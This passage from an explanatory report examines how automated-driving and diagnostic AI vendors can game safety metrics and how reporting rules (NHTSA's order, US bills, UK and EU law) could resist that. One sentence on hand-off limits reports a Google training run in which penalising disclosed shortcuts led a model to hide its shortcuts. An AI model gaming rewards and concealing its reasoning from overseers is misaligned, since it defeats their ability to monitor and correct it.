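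- **California's Public Utilities Commission** fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise also lost its state permit.

The law firm's conclusion seems to conflict with Cruise's later admission of intent. The firm was judging the evidence it had seen by January 2024, while Cruise made the admission as part of a negotiated settlement, and no court tried the question of intent. Cruise gave NHTSA the video, which makes it less likely that the company planned to hide the dragging permanently, but its written reports were still incomplete.

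### Four findings an auditor can reach

| Finding | What the auditor has to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest limitation | The vendor could not reasonably close a gap in its data, and it disclosed the gap alongside the figure | Tesla's warning to European regulators that it cannot adjust fleet-wide results for weather |
| Poor definition | The vendor followed its stated rule, but the rule does not fit the claim, and a better one would change the result substantially | A crash rate that includes only crashes with the system active at impact |
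| Misleading presentation | An ordinary reader would draw a conclusion from the claim that the data do not support | A comparison of airbag crashes with milder tow-away crashes |
| False report | A statement was untrue or left out required information, and the vendor had the correct information at the time | Cruise's reports to NHTSA |

None of the first three findings requires proof of intent. A false report needs correcting whatever the motive, but a criminal case usually requires evidence of what people knew and intended.

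One safety claim can justify several findings. On its public website, Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may raise or lower the US average, yet calls the safety benefit of Full Self-Driving "clear and undeniable". It makes a weaker claim to European regulators. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters said its comparisons amounted to misleading marketing. Tesla's comparison of airbag crashes with tow-away crashes supports a finding of misleading presentation, because Tesla could have compared crashes of the same type. The comparison does not by itself support a finding of false reporting, because Tesla discloses which crashes it compares.

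Regulators can often act on what a product or report did without establishing why. The EPA defines a defeat device as a device that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission controls. NHTSA obtained its penalty from Cruise without an admission of bad faith. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA noted that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the maker could have foreseen the misuse. Tesla recalled the software without any finding about the company's motives.

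Waiting for proof of intent would leave a misleading figure in use, possibly for years. It may also be unclear who is responsible for correcting it. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. As of May 2026, the commission had brought no enforcement action against Tesla.

Auditors should word their findings to match their evidence. For the invented fleet with 137 crashes under a 30-second window, an auditor can write that the vendor's five-second rule left out 34 of them, and publish both rates. The auditor would need evidence of motive to write that the vendor hid those 34 crashes. If that evidence proved weak, the vendor could use the unsupported accusation to discredit the corrected rate as well.

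## Writing reporting rules that are hard to game

Companies tend to respond to a reporting rule by changing whatever is easiest to change. Before adopting a rule, regulators should ask how a company could improve its figure without preventing any crashes, and which other figure they would need to detect this.

### NHTSA's decisions of May 2026

NHTSA considered most of the options when it answered 14 comments on renewing its Standing General Order. Most commenters supported the renewal but wanted changes. NHTSA kept the Order as it was:

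- **Window:** It kept the 30 seconds, citing hand-off time and mode confusion.
- **Mileage:** It declined to collect fleet mileage, which would change the Order's focus and add to the burden.
- **Near misses:** It declined to require reports of near misses or of successful automated interventions, again because of the burden.
- **Verification:** It declined to add independent checks, which would delay the reports. It also considered technical requirements such as cryptographic audit logs outside the scope of a reporting rule.
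- **Level 2 systems:** It rejected a request to drop them, because reports on these systems had informed numerous investigations.

NHTSA mainly argues that the reports only need to help it decide what to investigate, since it can demand mileage and other details during an investigation. This can work. In May 2026, the agency opened an investigation of Avride, a developer of automated vehicles, after reviewing its crash reports and video, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). NHTSA could see a pattern of crashes involving lane changes and obstacles without knowing how far Avride's cars had driven.

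The argument is weaker when a system crashes often per mile but drives few miles. Without mileage data, NHTSA could overlook that system and investigate a safer one that has more crashes only because more people use it.

The reporting burden is also modest so far. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies. At two hours each, they would cost about $2.4 million in labor, or $22,000 per company on average. A monthly mileage total would add little for a company that already collects the data, but a separate report on every near miss could add a lot.

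### An order or a regulation

The current Order, issued in April 2025, lasts three years. NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation, which need not expire and would be harder to weaken. But if companies found a way around the regulation, fixing it would take longer. NHTSA has amended the Order three times since 2021, while changing a regulation normally takes a proposal, a comment period and a final rule. The regulation should therefore set a date for reviewing its definitions.

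The plan has moved slowly. In *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, written when the Order was still due to expire in April 2026, the law firm Honigman expected a proposal that November. In May 2026, NHTSA still described the rulemaking as planned. The Office of Management and Budget lists a related plan to seek comment on how to assess automated driving systems, including metrics to track safety outcomes. That rule could eventually cover some of what the Order leaves out. The administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

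Congress may act first. In May 2026, a House committee voted 62-2 for a transportation bill that would write the Order's incident reporting into law for automated trucks (Peters, Fischer and Little 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The bill would also commission a study of whether current reporting on automated driving systems is adequate. The surface transportation bill was still in dispute in mid-November (Wilson 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

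A second bill before the U.S. Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, covers automated driving more broadly. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft that would replace the Order with a national repository of serious crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged. States could not require crash reports that the repository already covers. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that the draft would require less extensive crash reporting. If Congress replaces the Order, it should keep the 30-second rule, because otherwise "engaged" could mean only engaged at impact.

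### Choosing a window

A vendor can still get around a 30-second window by having its system hand off earlier. The system can rarely predict a particular collision that far ahead, but it can identify places where collisions are likely. Suppose a system crashes ten times a year in construction zones. After an update, it returns control 40 seconds before each zone, and drivers then crash there eight times a year. Those eight crashes happen outside the window, so the assisted count drops by ten even though there are only two fewer crashes.

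The update is still an improvement, so a regulator should not forbid it. A driver with 40 seconds' notice is also better prepared than one with only a second. To see the full effect, the regulator needs the fleet's total crashes, in both assisted and manual driving, and a list of the places where the system usually hands control to the driver.

Requiring crash rates at several windows is better than requiring them at one. If the rule has only one cutoff, a company can lower its reported rate by moving hand-offs just beyond it. With several, it could lower all the rates only by lengthening lead times across the whole range, which would often give drivers more time to react.

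A company can also avoid reporting a crash by deciding that its system didn't cause it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor incidents caused by the engaged system and to report critical ones to the authority that approved the system. A manufacturer could leave out a crash by concluding that the system had already disengaged, or that it was engaged but not at fault. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, also requires monitoring, notification of safety-critical events and regular reports to the authority.

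NHTSA defined "crash" broadly to limit judgment calls. As a result, its data include crashes the system did not cause. That is acceptable for raw reports if a regulator or auditor, rather than the vendor, decides which crashes to remove.

### Requiring mileage

In their June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office, Senators Markey and Blumenthal demanded that companies disclose:

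- miles traveled and the number of vehicles deployed
- crash severity, road type and operating conditions
- the data and method behind any public safety claim

Markey's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Congress in January, would require companies to report miles every month, divided by model, model year, major software version, county and type of road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*, from Representative Mullin's office, describes a House version that would also require mileage reports. The draft Sidley describes would require only quarterly totals of the miles driven with an automated driving system engaged, for at least five years.

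A company that reports a single rate for all its miles could improve that rate by adding easy miles, for example by encouraging customers to use its system mainly on highways. Koopman calculates that major collisions are about three times as frequent per mile off highways. Tesla's mix of miles moved the other way. It reports that the highway share of miles under Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on its newer hardware fell from 73% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in 2025 as a whole. That shift alone would raise a combined crash rate by about 13%, even if the system drove equally well.

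The AV Safety Data Act's breakdown by road type would expose that shift, but the bill has a gap for Level 2 cars. Their monthly reports could include only data collected while the system was engaged or in the 30 seconds before an unplanned stop. Without manual miles, a regulator could not calculate how the manual crash rate changes when crashes move into the manual group. The restriction limits what data is collected about private drivers, but a manufacturer could report its fleet's total manual miles without identifying anyone.

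The better objection to requiring mileage reports is that many manufacturers do not have the data. Most of the manufacturers NHTSA questioned during its Autopilot investigation learned of crashes mainly from customers' claims, and a mileage rule could push them to collect much more information about their customers. Manufacturers could instead estimate mileage from a random sample of owners who agree to share theirs, and publish the margin of error.

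### Reporting near misses and hand-offs

Crashes are so rare that a dangerous software update may take months to show up in a crash rate. Near misses would reveal it sooner. Tesla cites near misses in its own favor, telling European regulators that Full Self-Driving has 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking activations per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

That figure has the same weakness as a crash rate with a short window. If the driver takes over and emergency braking activates a second later, the activation could count as manual. A vendor that publishes such a comparison should state its attribution rule for near misses as well as crashes.

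Vehicles can count hand-offs by cause automatically, and an auditor can review a random sample in detail. Reporting every hand-off individually would be impractical. If drivers took over once every 20 miles, the 1.9 billion miles driven under Full Self-Driving in 2025 would have included 95 million hand-offs. Documenting them would take 190 million hours at the two hours NHTSA allows for a crash report.

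Regulators should not set a maximum number of hand-offs, because a limit would penalize caution, as California's disengagement reports did. A company could also meet the limit by relabeling hand-offs as "routine". Similarly, in an AI training run that Google described in October 2026, accidentally penalizing shortcuts disclosed in a model's written reasoning raised the share of shortcuts that went undisclosed.

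Counting emergency braking as a near miss creates another bad incentive, because a company could lower its count by making the braking less sensitive, even though crashes would rise. A count based on physical measurements, such as how hard the car braked or how little time remained before a collision, would be harder to lower by changing a software setting.

The senators also want reports of traffic violations, sudden stops, interference with emergency vehicles, and incidents involving school buses, pedestrians and cyclists. The AV Safety Data Act covers part of that list. It would count an unplanned stop if the vehicle blocks a travel lane and cannot continue without retrieval, manual intervention or help from a remote operator. California's count of immobilizations is narrower because it leaves out cars that continue by themselves after remote advice.

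If a bill counts only remote interventions on stopped cars, a company could lower its count by having remote staff step in while the car is still creeping forward. That might keep traffic moving, but it would hide how much help the system needs. Companies should therefore report every remote intervention and how many seconds, if any, the car was stopped.

### Independent checks and the Dutch approval

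NHTSA's objection that verification would cause delays applies to checks made before the first report. A company could still file within five days, and an auditor could check a random sample later. NHTSA expects 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year, so a 5% sample would be about 185 reports. If each audit took 20 hours, the audits would take 3,700 hours a year, about a fifth of the Order's current estimated burden.

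The dispute over Tesla's approval in Europe shows what a regulator can leave unresolved without such checks. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026. According to *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* (Landes, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, RDW ran its own road and track tests but had not published an independent crash-rate analysis. RDW was also seeking authorization for the system across the EU.

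Tesla needed exemptions from UN Regulation 171. It asked, for example, to let the system start maneuvers even after warning an inattentive driver, and to let it exceed the speed limit in some cases to match surrounding traffic. Besides crash rates from North America, Tesla published two sets of European tests:

- Its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight countries with no major or minor collisions "due to" the system's performance.
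- On fixed routes in six cities, the system passed more than 99% of over 230,000 scenario tests, with no safety-critical events.

The absence of major collisions in 793,000 miles is weak evidence of safety. A system that averaged one every 2 million miles would still have a 67% chance of driving that far without one. The absence of minor collisions is stronger evidence. At the rate Tesla estimates for US human drivers, one every 229,000 miles, we would expect about 3.5 over the same distance, with only a 3% chance of none. But that human rate includes collisions caused by other people, while Tesla's European count covers only those due to its system. The engineering drivers may also have intervened more reliably than customers would.

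In the route tests, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed about 77. An independent reviewer should ask what counted as a failure, and whether a test in which the driver took over was a pass, a failure or neither.

Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council, a nonprofit, wants Tesla to give its data to a university and "have it independently verified by a qualified researcher", according to Landes. A Norwegian road official called Tesla's figures "self-produced" and said they were nearly impossible to compare with official accident statistics. RDW's tests, even if thorough, cannot replace a check of the crash rates, because a test track does not reproduce billions of miles of customers' driving.

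If verification became mandatory, a vendor could hire an auditor who checks its arithmetic but not its definitions. The regulator should therefore assign the auditor, draw the sample after the reports are in, and publish a description of what the auditor checked. The auditor also needs an outside list of crashes to find any that the vendor never reported.

### Releasing the data

Public release lets outsiders find mistakes that the regulator missed, as happened with NHTSA's own claim of a 40% fall in Tesla's crash rate. The main objections are trade secrets and privacy. The AV Safety Data Act would require NHTSA to publish everything companies submit in a machine-readable format. For unplanned stops, that includes the license plate, vehicle identification number, time and exact coordinates. Someone who knew when a passenger had taken a robotaxi might work out where they had been. Publishing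 a coded vehicle identifier and a less precise location instead would keep most of the data's value for an auditor.

NHTSA publishes its crash data monthly, with redactions. Companies may claim confidentiality for three parts of a report, but NHTSA warns that it may reject the claim. In their letter, the senators ask why the agency lets Tesla redact so much.

If a company can keep a report's narrative secret, it has a reason to put anything revealing there. A rule-maker can prevent this by adding public fields for the lead time, the cause of the hand-off and the software version. Giving each software release one code that is used in every report would let outsiders compare releases without learning how the software works.

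Disclosure also has to be mandatory, because companies with poor safety records have the least reason to join a voluntary program. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for automated vehicles. Covington reports that industry comments had suggested few companies would join, while safety advocates worried it would be too limited.

### Setting penalties

NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful responses to the Order, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, a single violation would reach the maximum after about 5,000 days. If each of the 123 late reports in NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla counted as a separate violation, together they would reach it in about 41 days.

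Actual penalties can be far below the maximum. Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million, about 1% of today's limit. A large company might consider such a penalty cheaper than publishing a damaging safety record.

Heavier fines for late reports would discourage companies from looking for crashes, because the deadline starts when a company has notice of a crash, and a company that looks for them has more deadlines to miss. Regulators should also require companies to test how many crashes they detect, for example by comparing their records with police reports every year. Lower penalties for mistakes that a company finds and corrects itself would give it a reason to keep looking.

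Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them safety information that is false or misleading. A more serious offense applies if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

These offenses could deter omissions like Cruise's, but they do not apply to makers of Level 2 systems. The offenses could also lead companies to discourage engineers from writing down doubts, or to send regulators huge amounts of unsorted data to avoid accusations of withholding. A short list of required fields, certified by a named manager, would make omissions easier to prove.

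The British Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an ordinary car drives itself. In the United States, NHTSA told a commenter that misleading marketing was beyond the scope of its notice. A company can therefore comply with the Order while advertising a crash rate calculated under different rules.

### The EU AI Act and abstentions

The EU's AI Act covers many AI products outside driving but leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law. High-risk systems, which can include diagnostic software, must log events automatically. Their providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. Companies that give authorities incorrect or misleading information face fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

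The EU AI Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most high-risk duties, and August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. An auditor should check the amended law before accusing a vendor of missing a deadline.

The Act does not specify how to count abstentions in an accuracy figure, so a vendor could declare only the error rate for cases its system answered. The logging duty also does not expressly cover withheld predictions, so a buyer who wants them logged should require this in the contract.

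If a regulator capped only the error rate on answered cases, vendors could meet the limit by making the product abstain more often. If it penalized only abstentions, they could make the product guess. If it limited both, they could still keep hard cases out of the count by declaring blurry scans, for example, outside the product's intended use. The rule should therefore define coverage as a share of all cases that customers submit, including those the product rejects before analyzing them.

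### A model disclosure table

The example below uses the invented fleet with 200 crashes and the program that read 1,000 scans. It assumes the fleet also drove 50 million miles manually. The hand-off and data-loss figures are invented too.

| What the vendor discloses | Example |
|---|---|
| **Driving system** | |
| Miles, also divided by road type and software version | 100 million assisted, 50 million manual |
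| Crashes per million miles, counting those with the system active at impact as assisted | 0.40 assisted, 3.20 manual |
| The same, with a 1-second window | 0.70 assisted, 2.60 manual |
| The same, with a 5-second window | 1.03 assisted, 1.94 manual |
| The same, with a 30-second window | 1.37 assisted, 1.26 manual |
| Hand-offs by cause | Deliberate override 70%, button or stalk 26%, accidental 2%, system abort 1.5%, emergency braking 0.5% |
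| Crashes within 30 seconds of each kind of hand-off | Deliberate override 48, button or stalk 6, accidental 17, system abort 20, emergency braking 6 |
| Crashes for which the vendor received no telemetry | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| **Program that reads scans** | |
| Coverage | 80% |
| Answered-only error rate | 5% |
| Full-coverage error rate | 12% |
| Error rate if every abstention counts as an error | 24% |
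| Error rate after doctors read the declined scans | 6% |
| Abstentions without a logged prediction | 0 of 200 |

The vendor could use the first set of crash rates to advertise assisted driving as eight times safer than manual driving. With a 30-second window, assisted driving has a slightly higher crash rate than manual driving. Regulators should require vendors to publish the whole table alongside any figure they advertise, and to recalculate earlier years' figures whenever they change a definition.
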